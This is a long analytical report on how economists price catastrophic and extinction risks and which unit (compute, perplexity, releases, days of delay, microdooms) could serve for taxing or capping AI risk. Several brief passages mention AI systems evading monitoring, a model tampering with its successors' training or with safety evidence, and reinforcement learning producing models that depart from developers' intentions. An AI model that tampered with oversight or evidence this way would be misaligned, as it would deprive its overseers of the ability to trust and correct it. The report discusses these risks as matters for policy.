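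Martin and Pindyck call the estimates "speculative and largely illustrative", and they admit that the climate hazard is more likely to rise than to stay constant. By their scoring rule, averting all seven catastrophes instead of the best set would cost society about 1 percent of consumption at η = 2 and 2 percent at η = 4. Averting none would cost about 22 percent at η = 2. Testing projects one at a time ignores how they interact and so approves too many, but the wrongly added projects are all borderline. The mistake would be larger if the projects were as expensive as those in the two-period example.

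### When nobody survives

Extinction risks combine differently, because humanity has to survive every one of them and the chances of survival multiply. In an example invented for this report, ten independent sources each have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 percent, so the total risk is 65.1 percent.

Removing one of the ten sources raises the chance of survival to 0.9⁹, or 38.7 percent, which cuts the risk by 3.9 percentage points. Adding up that reduction for all ten sources gives 38.7 points. Pricing each source as though it were the only one gives 10 points per source, or 100 in total. Neither sum is correct, because removing all ten would cut the risk by 65.1 points.

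The correct total comes from removing the sources one at a time and recalculating after each removal. The first removal raises the chance of survival by 3.9 points, the fifth by 5.9 and the last by 10. Each removal makes the next more valuable, unlike in the consumption case. Separate pricing can therefore reject a good programme. If removing a source costs as much as 5 points of survival are worth, removing any one source alone is not worthwhile, but removing all ten gains 65.1 points for a cost equivalent to 50 points.

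Independent risks can be added if they are expressed as accumulated hazards instead of probabilities. A 10 percent chance of extinction corresponds to an accumulated hazard of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Ten such risks add up to 1.05, which corresponds to a 65.1 percent chance of extinction. But no single price per unit of hazard is right, because removing the first of the ten risks lowers the chance of extinction by 3.9 percentage points, while removing the last lowers it by 10.

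Elga gives an example with two risks. If humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one and a 40 percent chance of surviving the other, raising the 4 to 9 is better than raising the 40 to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (9% × 40%) instead of 3.2 percent (4% × 80%). When Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked people to divide a budget among several such risks, the participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. The researchers suggest showing decision makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of individual options.

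The effect is modest when every risk is small, as Elga agreed in reply to a reader. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90 and 99 percent, a small improvement to the lower chance is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement to the higher one. If the ten sources in the invented example each had a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 0.996 percent and the two ways of adding would give 0.991 and 1.000 percent, so separate prices are accurate enough for risks of that size.

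Background risk matters far more if it continues indefinitely. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 percent of its existing level. They had assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If r is the extinction risk per century from all causes and b is the biological part, Thorstad finds that the programme adds

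10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

expected years of life. The total risk enters this formula almost as a square. With r at 1 percent, one of the original models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. With r at 20 percent the cost is about 400 times higher, at $7,100 to $20,000.

Many people who argue for prioritizing extinction risks also put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Thorstad points out that this pessimism weakens their case, because a future that will probably end soon for some other reason is worth less to protect. But the 400-fold difference depends on the risk staying high in every century. If the other dangers amount to 20 percent this century and then almost vanish, they lower the value of removing one source of risk now by only about a fifth. Thorstad acknowledges that reducing risk would remain highly valuable if the period of danger were temporary in this way.

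### Poorer survivors or no survivors

Background risk raises the value of averting a catastrophe in Martin and Pindyck's model and lowers it in Thorstad's. The two results are consistent because the models consider different background risks. In Martin and Pindyck's model, other catastrophes destroy consumption and leave people alive but poorer, so further protection does them more good. The background risk in Thorstad's model is extinction, which would leave nobody for a project to protect.

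The formulas differ in the same way. With a constant yearly level of wellbeing v and extinction hazards h₁, h₂ and so on, the expected value of the future is

v / (δ + h₁ + h₂ + …)

Martin and Pindyck's formula subtracts each danger from the denominator, so any one change matters more when there are more dangers. The formula here has the opposite effect because it adds each danger to the denominator. The hazard price of carbon fell as the total hazard rose for the same reason. Thorstad's formula is a version of the one here with δ set to zero.

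Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, studied a case in between, where pandemics kill part of the population and economic slumps make everyone poorer. They valued a death using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their chance of dying, divided by the size of the cut. They set it at seven times lifetime consumption. With η at 2, the calculation then treats people who die as if they were still alive but had lost 88 percent of their consumption.

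Slumps and pandemics again each make the other more worth averting. In the milder of their two scenarios, with η at 3, ending the risk of pandemics like that of 1918 is worth about 10 percent of consumption, but it would be worth about a third less if there were no slumps. The value of a statistical life is also a marginal price, so it can't simply be summed across a population. Martin and Pindyck note that doing so for the whole US population gives about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next forty years.

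Martin and Pindyck's formula can be extended to two lethal dangers, a case they did not model. With the same numbers, averting one pandemic threat raises welfare by about 3 percent less if a second, equally dangerous one remains, because the second kills some of the people saved from the first. The effect is small because an average pandemic in the model kills only about 4 percent of the population. It is much larger for dangers that would kill everyone.

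Health economists have long studied the same problem for individuals under the name of competing risks. *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997) starts from the observation that "an individual cannot die twice". A vaccine against one disease does little for a child who is likely to die of another, and protecting the child from one disease gives the family more reason to guard against the rest. Dow, Philipson and colleagues found evidence of such spillovers in data from the United Nations' childhood immunisation programme, including between diseases with no biological link. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that judging a health programme only by its target disease may badly underestimate its benefits. Chang later worked out conditions for these spillovers and found that,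 if the conditions fail, some health investments can replace one another instead.

A person who is likely to die may have little use for money, and this "dead anyway" effect makes people willing to pay more for each extra percentage point of survival. But when there are other causes of death, removing one cause raises survival by fewer points. In a simple one-period model, the two effects cancel exactly if money is worthless to the dead. If the person wants to leave money to heirs, background risk lowers the amount they will pay to remove one cause. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, reach the same conclusion under assumptions they consider reasonable, and find that the reduction can be substantial for large background risks but is negligible for small ones. A society that pays for protection out of today's consumption is in the same position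 as the person with heirs, since its money is useful today even if humanity later dies out.

### When either source is enough, or both are needed

Independent risks overlap only partly. The problem is clearest when sources overlap completely or can do harm only together. Suppose two factories discharge waste into a river, causing $10 million of harm in total.

| | Either factory's waste is enough | Both factories' waste is needed |
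|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if one factory stops | $0 | $10 million |
| Sum over the two factories | $0 | $20 million |
| Actual harm | $10 million | $10 million |

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when either source would have caused it alone. Each factory's owner can truthfully say that stopping would make no difference, and rival AI developers can make the same argument about a dangerous system that others would build anyway. A tax equal to marginal damage is therefore zero for both factories. If each earns $3 million by polluting, both continue, and together they do $10 million of harm to earn $6 million. A correct marginal tax leaves them in the worse outcome, as in the town with the laundry.

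The Shapley value divides the harm into shares that do sum to the total. Each source's share is the harm it adds when the sources start up one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The first factory to start adds the full $10 million if either factory alone is enough to cause the harm, and the second adds it if both are needed. Each factory starts first in half of the orders, so its share is $5 million in both cases.

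The shares always sum to the total harm because the amounts that the sources add sum to that total in any order. Each of the ten extinction sources adds between 3.9 and 10 points, depending on its place in the order. Its share is the average across all orders, 6.5 points, and the ten shares sum to 65.1 points.

Shapley shares can also improve behaviour. If either factory's waste is enough to cause the harm and each factory earns $3 million, a charge of $5 million each would stop both, which is the best outcome. But shares that sum to the harm don't always give the right incentive. Suppose instead that the harm occurs only if both factories run, and each earns $6 million. The best outcome is for one factory to run, which earns $6 million and does no harm. With a charge of $5 million each, both still make a profit and keep running, and their combined earnings minus the harm are only $2 million.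 Charging each factory the full $10 million of harm it could prevent would make one of them stop, and the other would then owe nothing. This charge gives the right incentive because it equals the harm each factory adds when the other is running, even though the two charges would sum to twice the harm if both kept running.

Shapley shares can also be too high. Suppose either factory's waste alone is enough to cause the full $10 million of harm, and one factory earns $7 million and the other $4 million. Both should run, because their combined earnings of $11 million exceed the harm. But the smaller factory would shut down to avoid its $5 million share, even though closing prevents no harm. The larger one would then owe the whole $10 million and close too.

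For the ten extinction sources, the outcome depends on whether they act together. A charge of 6.5 points each would lead all ten to spend the equivalent of 5 points each on removing themselves, which is worthwhile when all ten are removed. But if only one source can be removed, the same charge leads it to spend 5 points to save 3.9. Calculating the shares also requires an estimate of the harm from every combination of sources, and ten sources have 1,024 combinations. An analyst who has those estimates and knows the cost of removing each source can choose the best combination directly, without setting a charge.

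## What could serve as the unit of AI risk

A charge on each source of risk needs a quantity to charge for. Carbon dioxide has an agreed unit, the tonne, so economists can debate the price per tonne. AI risk has no agreed unit, and the candidates range from arithmetic operations to days of delay.

### What made the tonne usable

A tonne of carbon dioxide is divisible, because a cement maker can cut its emissions by one tonne, or half a tonne, and keep producing. It is also measurable, because anyone with a fuel receipt can calculate the emissions, since burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Tonnes emitted in the same year are interchangeable, and each has a small, smooth effect, at least away from thresholds.

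For AI, let L be the cost of a catastrophe and p its probability. Suppose p depends on the amount q of some activity and on everything else, z, such as training methods and safeguards. One more unit of the activity then does expected harm worth

L × ∂p/∂q

where ∂p/∂q is the rise in probability per unit when z stays the same. A single price per unit makes sense if inspectors can count q and if ∂p/∂q is roughly equal for every unit. None of the main candidates passes all four tests:

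| Unit | Divisible | Measurable | Interchangeable | Small and smooth effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operation of computing | Yes | Mostly | No | Small, but perhaps not smooth |
| A point of capability | Partly | Partly | No | Unknown |
| One system or release | No | Mostly | No | No |
| A day of delay | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| A one-in-a-million chance of extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

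### Compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. It is fairly easy to count, because large training runs need large numbers of specialised chips. Lawmakers already use it to set legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

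Some frontier models now fall below California's line. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore seem too small to meet California's definition, though the law still covers Anthropic if even one of its models is above the line.

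backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements. Many proposed agreements rely on inspectors who watch the largest computing clusters, and they work less well if a smaller, unwatched cluster can train a dangerous model. Another user replied that the claim covers most Claude models but not all, so Anthropic's largest may well have used more.

Legislators could lower the line, but an operation has no fixed effect, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. Mowshowitz quotes someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who thinks such efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Giving each year's operations their own price, as EPA does with tonnes, would only partly solve this. Two labs may get very different results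 from the same number of operations in the same year, and labs keep many of their methods secret.

The risk also depends on what the operations are for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run of 10²⁶ operations raises the probability of a $1,000 trillion catastrophe by one in a million. Its expected harm is $1 billion, or $10 for every 10¹⁸ operations. On a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tax at that rate comes to $36 an hour. A hospital training a small model to read X-rays on the same chip would also owe $36 an hour, although its work adds practically nothing to the risk. Exempting small runs would spare the hospital, but it would bring back the dividing line, which capable models can fall below.

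Some people who know about these problems still favor compute as the unit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful about capping the compute that companies use for AI research than about blocking models that reach certain capabilities (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Like Baumol and Oates's pollution standards, a cap can be set without working out the harm that each additional unit does.

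### Capability and the dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a measure closer to what people worry about. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They call this stage pretraining. To test the result, they give the model N tokens of text it hasn't seen and record p_i, the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Then

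loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i and perplexity = e^loss

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss is ln 8, or 2.08, and its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

As Kaplan describes the proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Such a cap needs a unit just as much as a tax does.

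Loss does have advantages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan uses it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection is that it leaves out whatever the model learns from reinforcement learning. He illustrates this with four OpenAI models, whose figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news desk:

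| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period in OpenAI's published figures. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

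Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that about 52 percent of the progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have continued under a cap on perplexity, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a straight-line formula that predicts a model's capability from its perplexity and release date. Capability is measured by the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal perplexity, later ones scored higher by 6.9 points a year. The 52 percent is that rate divided by the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight score rose.

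Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The labs in the data were free to improve their pretraining. Under a cap, they would put more money and talent into everything else, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

Perplexity is also easy to game. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, since ln 0 is minus infinity, but can be arbitrarily capable otherwise. A less extreme method would be to halve the probability of every correct token and spread the probability this frees over thousands of nonsense words. Perplexity would double, but the model's top-ranked next word would usually stay the same. Kaplan's second objection is that labs can make their loss look worse in ways like these, at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

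Comparing labs is easier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. But Ivanov ran every model on the same texts and adjusted for the different ways they split words into tokens. The main result hardly changed between web pages, computer code and other writing. A regulator with access to closed models could test them the same way.

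Even a perfect measure of capability would be an odd thing to tax, because capability is a level and can't be added across models the way emissions are added across factories. Two models that score 150 each are not equivalent to one that scores 300. Harm also depends on how widely a model is used, since the same model can do more harm running on a million servers than on ten. A tax per point would therefore have to be multiplied by some measure of use, such as compute, which brings back the problem of the hospital.

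Scores for finished models at least include the effects of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. But the scores are rough. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154, with a confidence interval almost 7 points wide, which is about five months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 151 adds as much risk as going from 170 to 171. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's curve by saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

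Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more relevant to catastrophe than perplexity, but they make a single unit harder to define, since someone would have to decide how many points of evasion equal one point of speed-up.

### One system or one release

For regulators, the natural unit is the AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and the government to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas but expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is still poor.

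It makes sense to make decisions about individual AI systems, but they can't have a standard price. Nobody can release a tenth of a model to measure its effect, and the next model will be different. Suppose one system raises the probability of the $1,000 trillion catastrophe by one in a million and another raises it by one in a thousand. Their expected harms are $1 billion and $1 trillion. A flat fee at the average, about $500 billion, would block the safer system and cover only half the expected harm of the more dangerous one.

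It's also unclear what counts as one system. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small updates, none of them significant. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule would cover every incremental improvement. A fee per release would instead encourage companies to collect improvements and release them all at once. It would also miss any harm from models that a company only uses internally.

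An analyst can still estimate the total harm from one particular system. Pindyck did something similar when he divided the value of one specified large change by the tonnes involved. A single system has no equivalent of tonnes to divide by, so the average price is the total harm.

### A day of delay

Days are easy to count, and several current proposals work by adding them. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, which presumably explains most of the difference.

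Requiring a waiting period before each new model can be used to help with research has a larger effect. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
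|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in the two middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

A wait can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model. The added delay is limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

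A day of waiting therefore has no fixed value. Each of the first 14 days of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each of the next 46 delays it by about 1.9 days. A one-day delay to one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by less than two hours, though the comparison is a little unfair because the pretraining delay happens once and the wait recurs. All of these figures come from versions of one group's model, and Lifland says the estimates are highly uncertain.

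Using a day's delay in the arrival of dangerous AI as the unit would avoid this problem, but the value of a day would still depend on how people used the time. Suppose dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1,000 trillion catastrophe whenever it arrives. A day's delay then only postpones the expected loss, which is worth about $5.5 billion at a 2 percent discount rate. If safety research lowers the probability by one percentage point for each year of delay, a day is worth about another $27 billion. Either figure should be reduced by the benefits the technology would have provided in the meantime.

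People who want a slowdown disagree about the shape of this curve. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. If safety depends on a research programme that produces results only near its end, a few extra days may be worth almost nothing unless many more follow. In that case, no price per day could reflect their value.

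### A small slice of probability

The probability of catastrophe is the unit that best fits the theory. Around 1980 the decision analyst Ronald Howard introduced the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, to compare everyday risks. People who work on existential risk have adapted it into the "microdoom", a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Some prefer the basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, which equals 100 microdooms. People in the field use these units mainly to compare projects, for instance by how much grant money it takes to reduce the risk by one basis point.

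Prices for these units are easy to calculate. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a life, and values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at $100,000 a person. At the same rate, avoiding a microdoom is worth $10 a person, or about $3.4 billion for the United States, and avoiding a basis point is worth $340 billion. These figures count only Americans alive today. The calculation works best for small risks, since the value for a 1 percent risk is already more than a year's output per person, which is around $85,000.

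Microdooms are also interchangeable as long as the total risk stays small, so one from a careless lab is as bad as one from a stolen model.

Nobody can count microdooms. Jones cites a survey in which more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent for existential risk from AI, depending on the exact question. The difference in wording changed the median by 50,000 microdooms. No inspector could look at a training run and tell whether it contributed three microdooms or three thousand, and the company that knows most about the run would gain from reporting a low estimate.

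Officials know fairly precisely how much carbon is emitted, and argue about the harm per unit. The definition of a microdoom already fixes the harm per unit, so all the uncertainty is in the number of microdooms. A rough guess at that number may be enough for a grant-maker choosing between two projects, but a tax authority would have to defend its count in court.

### What existing tax proposals charge for

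Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey proposals from American politicians and economists. Among the economists, Korinek and Lockwood look at how governments could raise revenue as more income goes to the owners of capital. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax on automation because firms that replace workers ignore the spending those workers can no longer do. The proposals charge for very different things:

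| Proposal | What it charges for |
|---|---|
| Virginia's data centre tax, which lawmakers have approved | Electricity |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | Not settled, with attention to data centres' energy use |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | The stock of large AI companies, once |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms |
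| Korinek and Lockwood's options | Compute, tokens, AI services, consumption, capital or rents |
| Falk and Tsoukalas's tax | Automation |

The economist Charles Jones has also asked whether to tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A tax on chips is simpler to collect than a tax on operations, but the owner pays the same whether a chip runs day and night or sits idle.

For some harms these units work well. In Ohio's data centre corridor, the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A kilowatt-hour more or less passes all four tests for that harm, because utilities already meter it and each one adds about as much strain as the next on the same grid at the same time. Even so, Faivre and Cen show that the choice of unit matters, because a tax on electricity used encourages companies to use less,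 while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand steadier. It's also hard to say which electricity is for AI, because running a search engine, for example, also produces data that companies use to train models.

A kilowatt-hour is a much worse unit for catastrophic risk, which Faivre and Cen include among the harms of AI. It has every weakness of compute and some of its own, since a more efficient chip performs more operations with the same electricity.

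An earlier paper, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023), proposed taxing misalignment directly, with a tax based on a company's revenue multiplied by its misalignment. Alignment here means that the future a system brings about matches what humanity wants. The paper represents what humanity wants as a huge table in which each person's row records their considered judgements of possible futures. Turning the table into a decision requires a rule for combining people's preferences, and the paper doesn't commit to one. Two honest assessors could therefore choose different rules and calculate different tax bills for the same company.

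Multiplying misalignment by revenue creates other problems. If misalignment is scored from 0 to 1, a hypothetical company that earns $10 billion with a score of 0.02 has the same $200 million tax base as one that earns $200 million with a score of 1. The two seem unlikely to be equally dangerous. A lab that keeps a badly misaligned model to itself and earns nothing from it would also owe nothing.

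### The case for an imperfect unit

Fuel is a proxy too, since a carbon tax on petrol charges for litres and not for lost crops. The proxy doesn't have to be as good as that to be worth taxing. Suppose developer i does harm h_i with each unit of compute and responds to a tax of t per unit by cutting r_i t units. It gives up its least valuable units first, so the cut costs it ½r_i t². The government has to charge everyone the same rate. The net gain is

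Σ (h_i r_i t − ½r_i t²)

which is greatest when

t = Σ h_i r_i / Σ r_i

The best uniform tax is therefore an average of the harms, with more weight on developers who respond more to the tax. For example, a careless lab's compute might do $10 of harm per unit and a careful lab's $1. If the labs respond equally, the best tax is $5.50, and it achieves 60 percent of what a separate, exact tax on each lab would. If the careful lab responds nine times as strongly, the best tax falls to $1.90 and achieves only 33 percent. In both cases, the uniform tax is crude but better than no tax.

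Ivanov makes a similar point about the perplexity cap, arguing that halving the rate of progress is better than doing nothing and may even be the right amount of slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters but still finds it highly useful.

A proxy tax also raises money, even if it changes no one's behaviour. Faivre and Cen would spend some of it on inspectors and auditors, whom governments struggle to hire because private companies pay more. For a government without an effective AI regulator, this revenue may be the best reason to start with an imperfect unit. Companies also already know how to file taxes, and governments know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

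### When companies switch or simply pay

The calculation for the two labs assumes that they respond to the tax by doing less. They may respond by doing something else. If z in the earlier formula is the amount of reinforcement learning, and a tax on pretraining changes it, each unit of pretraining that the tax removes lowers the probability of catastrophe by

∂p/∂q + ∂p/∂z × dz/dq

where dz/dq is negative if labs replace one with the other. The whole expression can be negative, in which case the tax makes the world more dangerous. For example, let each unit of reinforcement learning add three times as much risk as a unit of pretraining. A lab that cuts ten units of pretraining then lowers the risk only if it adds fewer than 3.3 units of reinforcement learning.

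This is Kaplan's third objection to a limit on loss, and probably his strongest. He thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Taxing total compute would remove this way around the limit, because both stages of training use compute. Companies could still avoid the tax with better algorithms, or by moving their computing to a country with lower taxes, a danger Faivre and Cen raise for taxes on electricity and water.

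A proxy tax also can't settle whether a particular system should go ahead. Letting producers continue if they pay the tax works well for cement, because no single tonne matters much. But when one system could change the whole outcome, the company that expects the largest profit will pay and continue. If the catastrophe then kills everyone, the revenue can't compensate anybody.

Charging for the system's own expected harm has the same problem. Suppose experts put the probability that a planned system will cause the $1,000 trillion catastrophe between one in a million and 1 percent. The correct charge is between $1 billion and $10 trillion. A large AI company could pay $1 billion and continue, but no company could pay $10 trillion. Whether the company can proceed therefore depends on the probability estimate, which can't be obtained by measuring compute, perplexity or electricity.

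## What to compare one AI system against

To say that an AI system adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, an analyst has to compare that probability with what it would have been without the system. This baseline is easy to define for a tonne of carbon dioxide, because the analyst can rerun the model without the tonne and hold everything else fixed. It is much harder to define for an advanced AI system, because releasing the system may also change the things the analyst would hold fixed.

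### Why the baseline moves

The argument against a fixed baseline has four steps:

1. A marginal damage price is valid only if the extra unit leaves the baseline path unchanged.
2. In AI, the unit that companies and regulators decide about is a whole system or release.
3. An advanced system may change economic growth, the pace of technology and the behaviour of other developers.
4. The harm that the system does, and the value of that harm in today's money, depend on all of these.

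If every step holds, a single path is not enough, and the analyst has to compare two whole futures, as Dietz and Hepburn did for climate policy.

The fourth step is the easiest to check. Under EPA's central parameters, $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about $36 today if consumption per person grows 1.5 percent a year, but would be worth only about $4 if AI raised that growth to 5 percent. If the harm is a fixed share of consumption instead of a fixed sum, the faster growth lowers its present value by only about a third.

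The third step is the one most open to dispute.

### One decisive system or many small steps

Developers' own documents give reasons to think one AI system could be decisive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles, to two years' worth in one year, for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic warns that the other dangers on its list, such as help with biological weapons, could then develop very quickly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold. Google warns that anyone with unrestricted access to such a model and enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful capabilities.

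But Google expects the earlier stages of acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Gould and Bostock's result also suggests this, since a lab that holds back its newest model can carry on with one that is only slightly worse. On this view, risk builds up over many releases. If fifty releases each carried a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.5 percent, and no single release would account for much of it.

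Both views can also be partly right. Anthropic worries that a model AI companies use heavily in their own work could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. One system could then determine the outcome long before anyone noticed, while every later release looked like another small step.

The gradual view seems better supported for ordinary releases, because successive frontier models are so close together. The most likely exception is the first system that can run AI research by itself. But even on the gradual view, marginal pricing only partly works. If each release is a small step, growth and the discount rate barely change from one to the next. However, one company's release may well make its rivals hurry, whereas a truck's emissions don't lead a power station to emit more. The baseline can therefore move even if no single system is decisive.

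### Three comparisons for one release

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a new system. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds a system like this | 2% |
| The company releases it, and rivals carry on as planned | 7% |
| The company holds back, and a rival releases a similar system a month later | 6.9% |
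| The company releases it, and rivals respond by skipping tests and releasing riskier systems | 12% |

The release adds 5 points of risk compared with a world that never builds such systems. It adds 0.1 points compared with a rival's release a month later, because it only removes a month of safety research. If rivals respond by skipping tests, the release adds 5.1 points compared with holding back, and 10 compared with a world without such systems. For a catastrophe that costs $1,000 trillion, the charge for the same release could be $50 trillion, $1 trillion, $51 trillion or $100 trillion.

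The right figure depends on who is deciding. A government negotiating a treaty that would bind every developer should compare the release with a world in which no one ever builds such systems. A company deciding alone should compare what would happen if it released the system with what would happen if it held back, including how its rivals would react. It can use the 0.1 figure only if its rivals will do the same thing whatever it does.

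The length of the rival's delay also matters. If safety research lowers the risk by about one point a year, a one-month lead is worth roughly 0.1 points and a three-year lead is worth 3.

Rivals might also react by becoming safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a leading developer's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. In the example, if rivals copied the company's safeguards and the risk ended up at 6 percent, it would be 0.9 percentage points lower than if the rival went first. But Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the release could either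 raise or lower the risk.

Holding back can change the baseline too. Lifland wants a pause in AI research partly because it would signal seriousness to China before negotiations on an international slowdown. If the signal worked, the pause would reduce risk by far more than 0.1 points, the reduction in the example when one company waits alone.

### Marginal risk in the developers' safety frameworks

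The three leading American developers all include a comparison with their rivals in their safety frameworks. Two of them call the result "marginal risk". This is the extra risk from a whole release, given the other models in the world, and it need not be small. "Marginal" therefore means something different here than in "marginal damage price".

Google's framework applies the idea to misuse. Once a model can help someone cause severe harm, Google must judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, partly by considering what other public models can do. If similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also accept weaker protection against theft if that protection matches the security of comparable models.

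Google's rules for models that might automate research or act against their developers' intentions omit the wording about marginal risk from deployment. This makes sense because a second misaligned model is another source of danger, even though a terrorist who already has one capable model gains little from a second.

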